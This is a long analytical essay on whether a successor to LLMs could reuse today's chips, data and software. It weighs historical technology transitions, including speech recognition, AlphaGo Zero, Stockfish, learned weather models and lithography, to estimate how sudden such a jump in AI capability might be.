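A University of Illinois course compares a GPU to a kitchen in which one person calls out each step of a recipe and all the cooks carry it out together, though each may have different ingredients. Programs full of if-then choices therefore run badly on GPUs, as do programs that repeat a step three times for one piece of data and 300 times for another. GPUs also finish a huge amount of work per second, but any single result takes longer.

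AI chips are best at multiplying two large grids of numbers, which accounts for most of the work in a neural network. Multiplying two $n \times n$ grids takes about $2n^3$ operations but involves only $3n^2$ numbers, including the result. With $n = 4{,}096$, a chip does about 2,700 operations for each number it moves to or from memory.

That ratio matters because chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only about $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ such numbers a second, so it must do roughly 600 operations per number fetched to reach its peak speed. Multiplying a grid by a single list of $n$ numbers takes only two operations per number in the grid, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

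An LLM writing for one user reads all its weights to produce each token. Providers get more out of each read by using the same weights to answer many users at once. Diffusion models do it by working on several tokens per read, so their speed advantage is partly a product of today's chips.

A brain-like learner could use existing chips less efficiently if it changed its weights after every experience. Developers could not batch many copies together, because each copy would soon have different weights, and running a single copy would leave most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Developers might solve this by having many copies share one set of weights and pooling what they learn, but only if the algorithm tolerates pooling. Without batching, existing datacenters could run fewer copies, so estimates of millions of copies based on LLMs may not apply.

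### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, until suitable chips became available. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team needed two cores and four GPUs for the same task.

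Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, show how existing hardware can hold back a newer idea. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which are built to multiply grids of numbers. Researchers could not easily test them at scale, so it was hard to tell whether the idea was weak or the hardware did not suit it.

A successor that does well in tests on GPUs will also be able to use the rest of the GPU stock. The hardware lottery therefore makes a compute overhang more likely.

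A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked Byrnes whether GPUs would be useful for an architecture very different from today's. Byrnes thinks they would work well enough, though not optimally. He points out that Nvidia originally designed them for graphics, and that people already use them to run many algorithms other than deep neural networks. He expects the new paradigm to need some software work first, which researchers would do early, while everyone else still considers the paradigm irrelevant.

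Another commenter agreed that some translation to GPUs would be possible, even for a system that combined neural networks with symbolic logic. But someone would have to devise and carry out the translation, which might delay progress for years if the original version was very inefficient.

The disagreement is mostly about when the software work happens. If researchers do it before the first striking result, as Byrnes expects, outsiders get no warning from it. If a slow prototype impresses people first, everyone will know what is coming while programmers speed it up. Byrnes's timing seems more likely for a method that has to learn for a long time before it does anything impressive, since its developers could hardly get there with code that runs a thousand times too slowly. And if he is right that one gaming GPU is enough, they could tolerate a lot of inefficiency. Years of delay after a slow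 prototype also look less plausible now that LLMs can do much of the programming.

### Chips for one design, and designs for other chips

The hardware could become less reusable if more of it suited only LLMs. Etched, an American start-up, announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a particular model's weights into a chip's circuits, and its first chip contains a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Leaving out everything a model does not need makes a chip faster and cheaper to run. But an Etched chip would be useless to a successor without transformer layers, and a Taalas chip can't run a different model, including a newer LLM.

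So far such chips make up very little of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GPUs provide over 66% of the AI computing power in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia is keeping the general market while other specialised designs settle into niches, such as Groq's chips for fast responses and Cerebras' systems built around very large chips.

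Google's TPUs, the fastest-growing chips outside Nvidia, are less restrictive because they are built around multiplying grids of numbers, which suits most neural networks and not only transformers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of TPUs through the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It also reports that the world's capacity for running LLM agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so hardware is improving faster at what LLMs need. But part of the difference comes from memory and links between chips, and better memory would also help a brain-like learner.

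Some proposed successors would need different hardware. Unconventional AI, a start-up, designs models for oscillators, components that emit a signal at regular intervals. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes models that generate images with 1,024 to 16,384 linked oscillators. No oscillator chip exists for these models yet, so the company simulates the oscillators.

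Existing computers were therefore good enough for a demonstration, but the promised power savings depend on new chips. If such a design overtook LLMs, its owner would have to manufacture those chips before the design could be widely used. Chip companies already mass-produce small oscillators, which should help, but designing, testing and producing a new chip normally takes years, so the public would see the demonstration well before the large-scale effects. This is the clearest case in which inheriting less from LLMs would slow the shift, although the new chips could still go into existing datacenters.

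### Would anyone give up the chips?

Compute became so scarce in 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Second Thoughts reports that even rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, started to rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year.

Outsiders who want more than a modest amount also have to wait. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of lead times, made before the shortage.

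| Spending on compute | How to get it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a datacenter | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large datacenter, perhaps with a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

An outsider can rent enough computing power for a training run of around $10^{24}$ FLOP. That is 50 times what Byrnes thinks the new paradigm would need, and about three times the computation in a human lifetime. If either Byrnes's estimate or the human-lifetime figure is close to the true requirement, the shortage would hardly delay an outsider's first success.

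At the speed assumed above, Greenblatt's $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 93 million H100 hours, or about 43,000 chips running for three months. At $2 an hour this would cost $185 million, which some start-ups could raise (Unconventional AI raised $475 million in its first funding round). But cloud companies usually rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips at a time, and a customer who wants 43,000 during a shortage has to negotiate with companies that already have better offers.

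The owner of a leading LLM could reassign some of its own chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of them could finish the same run in 23 days, but customers would get slower service or OpenAI would run fewer experiments on LLMs. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the reassignment, so the public might not learn of the successor until it was ready.

The companies with the most chips are not always the ones with the best LLMs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Google is in a strong position because it owns about a quarter of the total and develops leading models. An outsider with a convincing result could try to partner with one of these owners, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic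 did with Amazon.

A company can quickly take over the use of a large datacenter if it values the datacenter more than the current user does. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with some 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Their owner also competed in LLMs but, according to Second Thoughts, could not make good use of Colossus 1. An outsider could make similar deals if its system clearly earned more per chip-hour than LLMs. Until then, it would be bidding with investors' money against companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

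Outsiders may have a smaller share of the world's AI compute in future. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that if the two start with a 20% share and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years.

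Alexander's claim that the scaling has already been done is therefore true mainly for incumbents. They could take a successor from a small demonstration to a very large run within weeks. An outsider would need months or years to do the same, unless it sold the idea or found a partner. According to Second Thoughts, the current leaders are at least as likely to absorb a start-up's new approach as the start-up is to overtake them.

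Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory that found the new paradigm first would therefore have much less existing compute to reuse, even with its government's full support.

### If demand for LLMs fell

A slump in demand would make chips available to anyone who could pay their running costs. At the average electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model, a chip that draws one kilowatt, plus another kilowatt for the rest of the datacenter, uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour. Staff and maintenance add to this, but the total would still be far below the $2 an hour assumed for an H100. Since the owner has already paid for the chip, an owner without better-paying customers would gain by accepting a much lower rent. An outsider could then rent many times more compute for the same money.

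Such a slump is possible because the owners depend on continued growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by the five largest owners was about to exceed the cash from their operations. If LLM revenue fell short of their expectations, they would probably stop ordering chips well before they switched any off.

The resulting overhang would last only a few years. If chip purchases stopped at the end of 2026, about 62% of all the computing power ever sold (33 million of 53 million H100-equivalents) would be less than a year old. If every chip lasted five years, at least that share would still be working four years later, but almost nothing would be left after five years. If chips lasted three years, the same decline would come two years earlier. Buildings and grid connections would outlast the chips, but a successor that arrived in the mid-2030s would need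 new chips to fill them.

A stall in LLM progress need not reduce demand for chips, however. Companies could keep finding uses for existing models for years, so the chips would stay in use even as laboratories came to doubt the paradigm. Researchers would then have a strong motive to try alternatives but no cheap hardware to try them on, which again favours laboratories that can reassign their own chips.

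The successor could itself reduce demand for LLMs. Once it did a customer's work better than an LLM, the customer would stop paying for the LLM, and the chips that had served it would become available for the successor. The first large block of chips would be the hardest to get, and each later one would be easier. A company that owned both systems could move all its chips to the successor as fast as its software and customers allowed.

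## Past successions in AI and other industries

Between 2009 and 2025, neural networks overtook older methods in speech recognition, image recognition, chess, Go and weather forecasting. Most of them reused something the older method had produced, such as its data, its judgements or the software around it. Those that inherited the most usually started close to the older method's level, while those that learned from scratch started far behind and improved at a rate that depended heavily on computing power. Studies of other industries find that reuse speeds up a takeover, while improvements to the old technology slow it down.

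### Speech recognition

Until about 2010, most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model, which treated speech as a chain of states, each a fragment of a sound. They used Gaussian mixture models to score how well each state fitted a short slice of the recording. Researchers had tried neural networks for the scoring two decades earlier, but networks with a single hidden layer were not good enough to replace the mixtures and mostly supplied extra inputs to the existing system.

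Deeper networks and faster hardware changed this from 2009. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how four research groups made the switch. To train a network, the groups needed the correct state for every slice of sound, but their recordings came only with transcripts. They used the old system to work out which state each slice belonged to, a step called forced alignment, and then trained the network to predict those states.

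The network then replaced only the mixtures. It estimates the probability of each state given the sound, whereas the hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. The researchers converted one into the other with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{sound} \mid \text{state}) \propto \frac{p(\text{state} \mid \text{sound})}{p(\text{state})}$$

where $p(\text{state})$ is how often the state appeared in the old system's labels. The rest of the recogniser, including the model of which words tend to follow which, stayed in place.

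In tests on voice searches, a more accurate labelling system always produced a more accurate network. The network was still not limited to the labelling system's accuracy, probably because labelling was the easier task. The labelling system was given the words and only had to find when each sound occurred.

The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong or, for Bing, the percentage of sentences. Google's old system had trained on far more speech than its network had.

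| Task | Hours of training speech | Old system | With neural network | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The change would have seemed sudden to someone who followed only results on telephone conversations, where the old system needed 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much as the new network, to do as well. On broadcast news, the same kind of network brought a routine improvement. On the small benchmark where the networks first succeeded, another group achieved a similar gain at about the same time by improving the old methods, so the two approaches started roughly level.

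Neural networks took longer to stop relying on older speech recognition systems than to outperform them. In 2014, *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* still described using labels from the old system as the standard approach. *Letter-Based Speech Recognition with Gated ConvNets* (2017) credits a 2013 system with ending this reliance completely, through a training rule that let the network find the timing of the sounds itself. For several years, therefore, the best systems were hybrids, and a user would have noticed only that dictation kept improving.

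### Image recognition

AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to wide attention in 2012, inherited a public dataset and hardware built for gaming, but no labels from the methods it beat. Researchers had assembled the dataset, ImageNet, to compare all kinds of image-recognition programs, and it supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs. AlexNet trained on them in less than a week using two Nvidia GPUs. Its basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s but lacked suitable hardware for two decades, an example of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

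AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. At that pace, AlexNet's improvement over the 2011 winner was worth

$$\frac{25.8 - 15.3}{2.4} \approx 4.4 \text{ years}$$

of progress, and it came after one year, so AlexNet was a little over three years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also found that the jump fell short of ten years' progress, though a trend that rests on two earlier contests is a weak basis for any such estimate. The change of pace was at least as important as the jump. Almost every leading team switched to convolutional networks within about a year, and by 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%. They could switch so fast because the photographs were public and the chips were cheap.

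In 2020 the vision transformer challenged convolutional networks, which had become the standard in computer vision. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. It has no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches are related, so it has to learn this from data. Google's first large vision transformer beat the best convolutional networks after training on a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. When trained only on ImageNet, it scored 77.9%, well below those networks.

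Two months later, Facebook's DeiT closed the gap without the private images. Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone, to match both the correct labels and the choices of a convolutional teacher. The student scored 81.8% without a teacher and 83.4% with one, slightly above the teacher's own 82.9%. Better training methods accounted for most of the improvement on Google's result, raising the score from 77.9% to 81.8%, and the teacher added only the last 1.6 points. Still, that gain is good evidence that distillation can work between different architectures. A convolutional teacher that scored 80.0% helped more than a transformer teacher that scored 81.8%, perhaps because it could pass on the assumption about neighbouring patches that the student lacked.

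### Chess

Chess comes close to a natural experiment, because two new neural-network approaches arrived within a few years of each other, and one inherited much more from its predecessors than the other, which inherited almost nothing.

A chess engine has a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation, which judges the positions that the search reaches. Experts had written the evaluation of Stockfish, the leading free engine, by hand. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, to evaluate positions and left the search in place. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network learned from the engine's evaluations of millions of positions, each made after a search of moderate depth. The network therefore learned to estimate, without searching, what the old engine had concluded after looking several moves ahead. Searching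 with this better evaluation then let the engine account for moves even further ahead. Search is thus one way for a student with no other source of knowledge to get far beyond its teacher, a problem that the weak-teacher experiments with LLMs left open.

In the main test, the new version won 24,193 games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. With a draw worth half a point, it scored 63.04%. Players express such a result as a difference in Elo, the standard rating scale:

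$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.6304}{0.3696} \approx 93$$

Chess programs had gained very roughly 50 Elo a year for decades, so one software update delivered roughly two years of progress. The update built on earlier work, however. Programmers had invented the method for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and a forum post quoted in Chess for All Ages (2020) says the method was first adapted to Stockfish about a year before its May 2020 release.

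Stockfish kept the old evaluation for a while. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, developers found in the same month that the engine gained another 20 Elo by using the network only when the two sides' pieces were roughly equal in value, and the old evaluation otherwise. They removed the old evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo weaker, according to *SF wiki exploration*. The network also ran on ordinary processors, so Stockfish's users could install the new version on the computers they already had.

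Leela Chess Zero followed the published method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting from the rules of chess and random moves. Volunteers lent their computers to generate its training games. In April 2018, a few months into the project, it finished last in the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final. The two then traded the title, and Stockfish was still using its handwritten evaluation when it won the title back by July 2020. After adopting a neural network, Stockfish dominated the following years.

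Leela took more than a year to get from the bottom to the top, and its progress was public, while Stockfish's network was ahead on the day it was introduced. Taken alone, these two cases suggest that inheritance makes a change look more sudden, though in Stockfish's case it also kept the step small and put the new system inside a familiar product.

AlphaZero also started from random play, without inherited knowledge, but it surpassed the Stockfish of the day after about four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating its practice games. Leela used nearly the same method, but its progress was slow and visible because it ran on volunteers' home computers. The comparison isn't exact, since Leela's volunteers also had to rebuild the software, but the most obvious difference is the amount of hardware available on the first day.

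Later, the older engine also inherited from the newer one. From 2021, Stockfish's developers trained its network partly on games that Leela had played, so Stockfish benefited from Leela's independent start.

### Go

The first versions of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. The program was given only the rules and started by playing random moves.

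In each position the program searches ahead, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and predicts the winner. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions, so the network can learn from it. Training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi$ holds the search's probabilities for each move and $p$ the network's. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

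After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0.

The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The comparison shows that imitation alone had a lower limit on playing strength, but not that starting with imitation harms later learning, because the imitating network never went on to practise against itself.

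AlphaGo Master is the better comparison for that because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also learned from human games and used some hand-designed inputs.

| Program | Learned from human games | Chips used to play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, final version | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

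AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still learned from human games, finished 1,119 points above it, so most of the improvement came from better algorithms and networks. Starting from human games may have caused the remaining 327-point gap, but differences in training time or Master's handmade inputs could also explain it. This result gives a little support to Byrnes's view that imitation hinders a learner, but Master was still far stronger than any human player.

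Despite its name, AlphaGo Zero also inherited DeepMind's chips, an experienced team, and the knowledge that search guided by neural networks works in Go. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo and that merging their two networks into one added about 600 more. A team without the earlier AlphaGo programs would have had to discover much of this for itself.

### How fast AlphaGo Zero passed the human range

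Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much ability a given increase in compute buys. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he read the ratings off the published training curve. Between hours 15 and 40 the program rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. If between 100,000 and a million people play seriously, that is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill. The program used 40/15, or 2.7 times, as much compute to get there, which gives

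$$\frac{1.9}{\log_{10}(40/15)} \approx 4.5$$

standard deviations for every tenfold increase.

Greenblatt settles on a lower figure, 2 to 4, which he calls a guess. Measuring progress at points along one training run makes it look faster than it would if each point had its own well-planned run, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Based on these figures, he thinks a program would need perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's.

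Byrnes and Greenblatt draw different lessons from Go. Byrnes argues that most of the work in building a Go program is getting it to a skilled human's level, and that going far beyond that takes little more. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that if the comparison holds, LLMs will already be doing a large share of human work when their successor arrives, and the successor will need a big company's hardware. He also points out that successive Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, even though a single training run did it in about a day.

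It took years to find a method that worked, but the finished method took a day to run. With a new paradigm, the public would see the slow development only if the developers released weaker versions along the way.

Later work on Go is relevant to another of their disagreements, whether inefficiency would hold back an early successor. The AI researcher Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2020 an open-source program called KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch 40-fold. So Go programs kept getting more efficient to train, as Greenblatt would expect. But AlphaGo Zero was already superhuman before this improvement, because DeepMind had enough chips to make up for the inefficiency.

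### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather forecasts come from physics simulations, in which a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Learned weather models inherited more from these simulations than any other successor in this section inherited from its predecessor.

They mainly inherited reanalysis data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran its physics model over past decades and continually corrected it with measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The result, ERA5, is an hourly record of the global atmosphere, including places where nobody took a measurement. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of it. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty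 such steps make a ten-day forecast.

The first learned weather models, around 2018, were crude and far behind conventional forecasts. Models from Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind closed most of the gap in 2022 alone. GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, beat ECMWF's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Learned models took about five years to overtake conventional ones, and because the ERA5 weather dataset was free, several companies reached that point at almost the same time.

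ECMWF soon followed with its own learned model, AIFS, and put it into regular service in February 2025. AIFS beats the physics model by up to 20% on some measures. ECMWF kept the physics model running alongside it, so forecasters did not have to switch all at once.

The inheritance also brought limits. AIFS has a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, close to that of the data it learned from, while the physics model's is about 9 kilometres. GraphCast's training penalised large errors heavily, which favoured predictions close to the average of the possible outcomes, so its forecasts become blurrier further ahead. Both models also need a complete estimate of the current atmosphere as a starting point, which they get from the physics-based system. Researchers have begun to remove this dependence. Aardvark Weather, published in 2025, makes forecasts directly from measurements, though its developers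 still trained it partly on ERA5.

Learned weather models therefore outperformed the physics-based system that supplied their training data while still relying on it for their daily inputs. A successor to LLMs could likewise be better at most tasks but depend on an LLM for years to prepare its inputs. Whoever controlled the LLM would then have some control over the successor.

### The AI cases side by side

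| Newcomer | What it inherited | Where it started | Time to overtake | How it looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech networks | Labels and most of the old system | About level | Up to 3 years | Smooth, with large steps on some tests |
| AlexNet | Public dataset, gaming GPUs | Ahead in its first contest | One contest | Sudden, about 3 years ahead of trend |
| DeiT | Public dataset, a teacher's choices | Slightly behind | 2 months after Google's model | Smooth |
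| Stockfish's network | The old engine's judgements and search | Ahead on arrival | About a year of development | A small step in a routine update |
| Leela | A published method | Last place | About 13 months | Fast but visible |
| AlphaGo Zero | Methods, chips and a team, but no games | Random play | 36 hours of training | Sudden |
| Learned weather models | Decades of reanalysis, starting conditions | Far behind | About 5 years | Smooth |

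The table includes only newcomers that succeeded. Many other methods, such as capsule networks, had access to the same datasets and chips but were never widely adopted, and nobody has compiled a list of them. The table therefore can't show how often a newcomer with a good inheritance succeeds. It is more useful for comparing how the successful ones took over, but seven cases are very few for that. The cases are also not independent, because most of them are part of the rise of deep learning as it spread to different fields.

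The tasks were also narrow, and most had an agreed score. Everyone could see how far behind Leela was, and Stockfish's developers could switch as soon as the network tested better. No single score covers everything people use LLMs for. A successor might be far ahead at research but behind at conversation, in which case users would switch at different times.

The cases show that both outcomes in the dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt have happened. Some new technologies became parts of the incumbent and improved it gradually. Another, which ignored human examples, went from no skill to superhuman performance in days. But it needed a task with exact rules that it could practise millions of times, and few of the jobs people want AI to do are like that.

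### Ten transitions in chipmaking

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) provides a better sample because it includes failures. It covers all ten new generations of lithography equipment that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. These machines print circuits on silicon by shining light or another form of energy through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a sensitive chemical, the resist. Each new generation could print finer detail than the one it challenged, and customers knew about it and wanted it. Yet some took over within a few years and others never did.

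Adner and Kapoor explain the difference with two conditions. One is whether the new machines could use existing masks and resists. They measured this by counting trade-journal articles about mask and resist problems, and checked the result against interviews with 32 industry experts. The other is how much the old machines could still improve. The finest detail a machine can print is

$$\text{resolution} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

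where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ depends mainly on the lens, and $k_1$ on the mask and resist. A generation's wavelength is fixed, but its makers can still fit better lenses, and better masks and resists help as well.

The table shows how long each newcomer took to outsell the dominant generation.

| | Old machines had little room to improve | Old machines had much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
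| Newcomer reused masks and resists | 4 cases, 3 years on average | 1 case, 7 years |
| Newcomer needed new ones | 2 cases, neither took over | 3 cases, over 11 years on average, including one that had not taken over |

All five newcomers that could reuse masks and resists won within about seven years on these averages, and the other five were slower or failed. If reuse made no difference, the chance that the five fastest of ten would be exactly the five that reused them is

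$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.4\%$$

That overstates the evidence, because the ten cases come from one industry and Adner and Kapoor knew the outcomes when they built their framework. A slow generation might also attract more articles about its problems. Adner and Kapoor reduced this risk by excluding articles published more than five years after a generation went on sale.

For a successor to LLMs, chips, training software and text are the counterparts of masks and resists. Whether the successor could use the existing ones would matter more than its performance in the laboratory. A design that needed new chips, like the oscillator models, would resemble DUV 248, a machine that went on sale in 1988 and took 11 years to become dominant, mainly because chemists had to invent a new kind of resist.

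The same assets can also prolong the use of an incumbent technology. While DUV 248 still lacked the resist it needed, a new type of mask improved the older machines' resolution from 500 to 350 nanometres, so DUV 248 had to perform better to replace them. Better chips and data would likewise improve LLMs. If LLMs kept improving, even a successor that could reuse everything might take years to replace them.

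Strong sales of an old technology are poor evidence that it is hard to replace, as the two failures in the lower left of the table help show. The incumbent held its position only because both challengers, electron-beam and X-ray machines, lacked suitable resists or masks, though it looked secure to an outsider. A third challenger that could use the existing resists and masks then replaced it quickly.

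### Hybrids and the last gasp

Carburettors, which mix fuel and air in an engine, lost the car market to electronic fuel injection in the 1980s. Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow studied how carburettor manufacturers responded. Some built hybrids, which were carburettors that used parts of the new electronic technology.

*Intergenerational Hybrids* (Furr and Snow, 2015) tests whether hybrid products are signs of a confused company or a way to learn. It finds that knowledge of the coming technology improved companies' existing products, and that companies that built better hybrids later made better products in the new generation. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* covers carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992 and looks at hybrids together with two other responses, improving the old product and retreating to a niche. These strategies improved performance, helped many of the companies survive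 and delayed the new technology's takeover.

Older AI technologies have also borrowed from newer ones. Stockfish improved by using Leela's games, and in 2022 researchers at Meta improved a convolutional network with design ideas from vision transformers until it matched them. Hybrids of attention and newer layers could likewise keep the transformer competitive, and companies that own an LLM would learn about the new technology while still selling the old one.

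Hybrids do not always help the newcomer, however. *Blocking and Bridging* examines when they help a company move to the new technology and when they obstruct the transition. It finds that either strategy works only if the company introduces its hybrid early.

A threatened technology may also improve faster than before. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, call this a last gasp and found it across twenty years of the carburettor industry. They warn that it can give incumbents false hope, but it can also defeat the challenger. If LLM progress sped up just as a rival appeared, it would be hard to tell whether the improvement would defeat the rival or only give LLM developers false hope.

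### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps across the history of technology, using data on 38 trends such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by the number of years that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

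About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance of a jump in a given trend over ten years. That is probably too high for an ordinary trend, since the researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress, though the data end before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

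These figures give Christiano's side a good starting point, but they need care when applied to AI. The rate is an average over all years, and years in which one technology replaces another are atypical. The test is also very strict for a fast-moving field. A successor that delivered five years of LLM progress overnight would not count as even a moderate jump, yet at the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, five years of progress would make the tasks AI can do about 100,000 times longer.

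Whether an event counts as a jump depends on the measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Grace also found far more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or value. A successor to LLMs is therefore more likely to produce a startling jump on one benchmark than a comparable one in economic output.

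Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. AlexNet was too small a jump to count, but it fits the pattern. If a new paradigm jumps ahead, the progress after it should also be faster, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

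One of the ten events involved something like a hardware overhang. The *Great Eastern*, an expensive steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, failed commercially as a passenger ship. In 1866 its owners used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable, a job its designer had not planned for. But two smaller ships had together laid the first cable eight years earlier, so the *Great Eastern* was probably useful rather than essential.

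Several of the largest jumps came when steady progress crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved in speed and range, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two pilots flew the whole way about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone following the progress of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming, even though the Atlantic record showed no sign of it. A new kind of AI might likewise learn very efficiently for years but lack one ability that every useful product needs, such as fluent language. Inheriting that ability from an LLM would make the eventual jump smaller.

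## How large a jump could be: estimates and a worked calculation

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and most forecasters who have put numbers on one in AI think it unlikely. In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress would happen before AI can do all AI research by itself, and about a 20% chance that one would happen at some point before AI is far beyond human ability. The size of such a jump would depend mostly on how much less compute the successor needs than an LLM. Inherited chips would mostly affect how soon the jump came.

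### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The figure is rough. In his post for Redwood Research, he estimates about 15-fold for one year, which would make two years 225-fold. He also warns that the comparison may not hold, since existing methods might never match the successor with any amount of compute.

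The 10% covers any sudden gain from better algorithms, including one that leaves LLMs in place, so a paradigm change accounts for only part of it. Greenblatt thinks more compute, more researchers and more help from AI all make a jump more likely. A new paradigm could inherit all three from LLMs.

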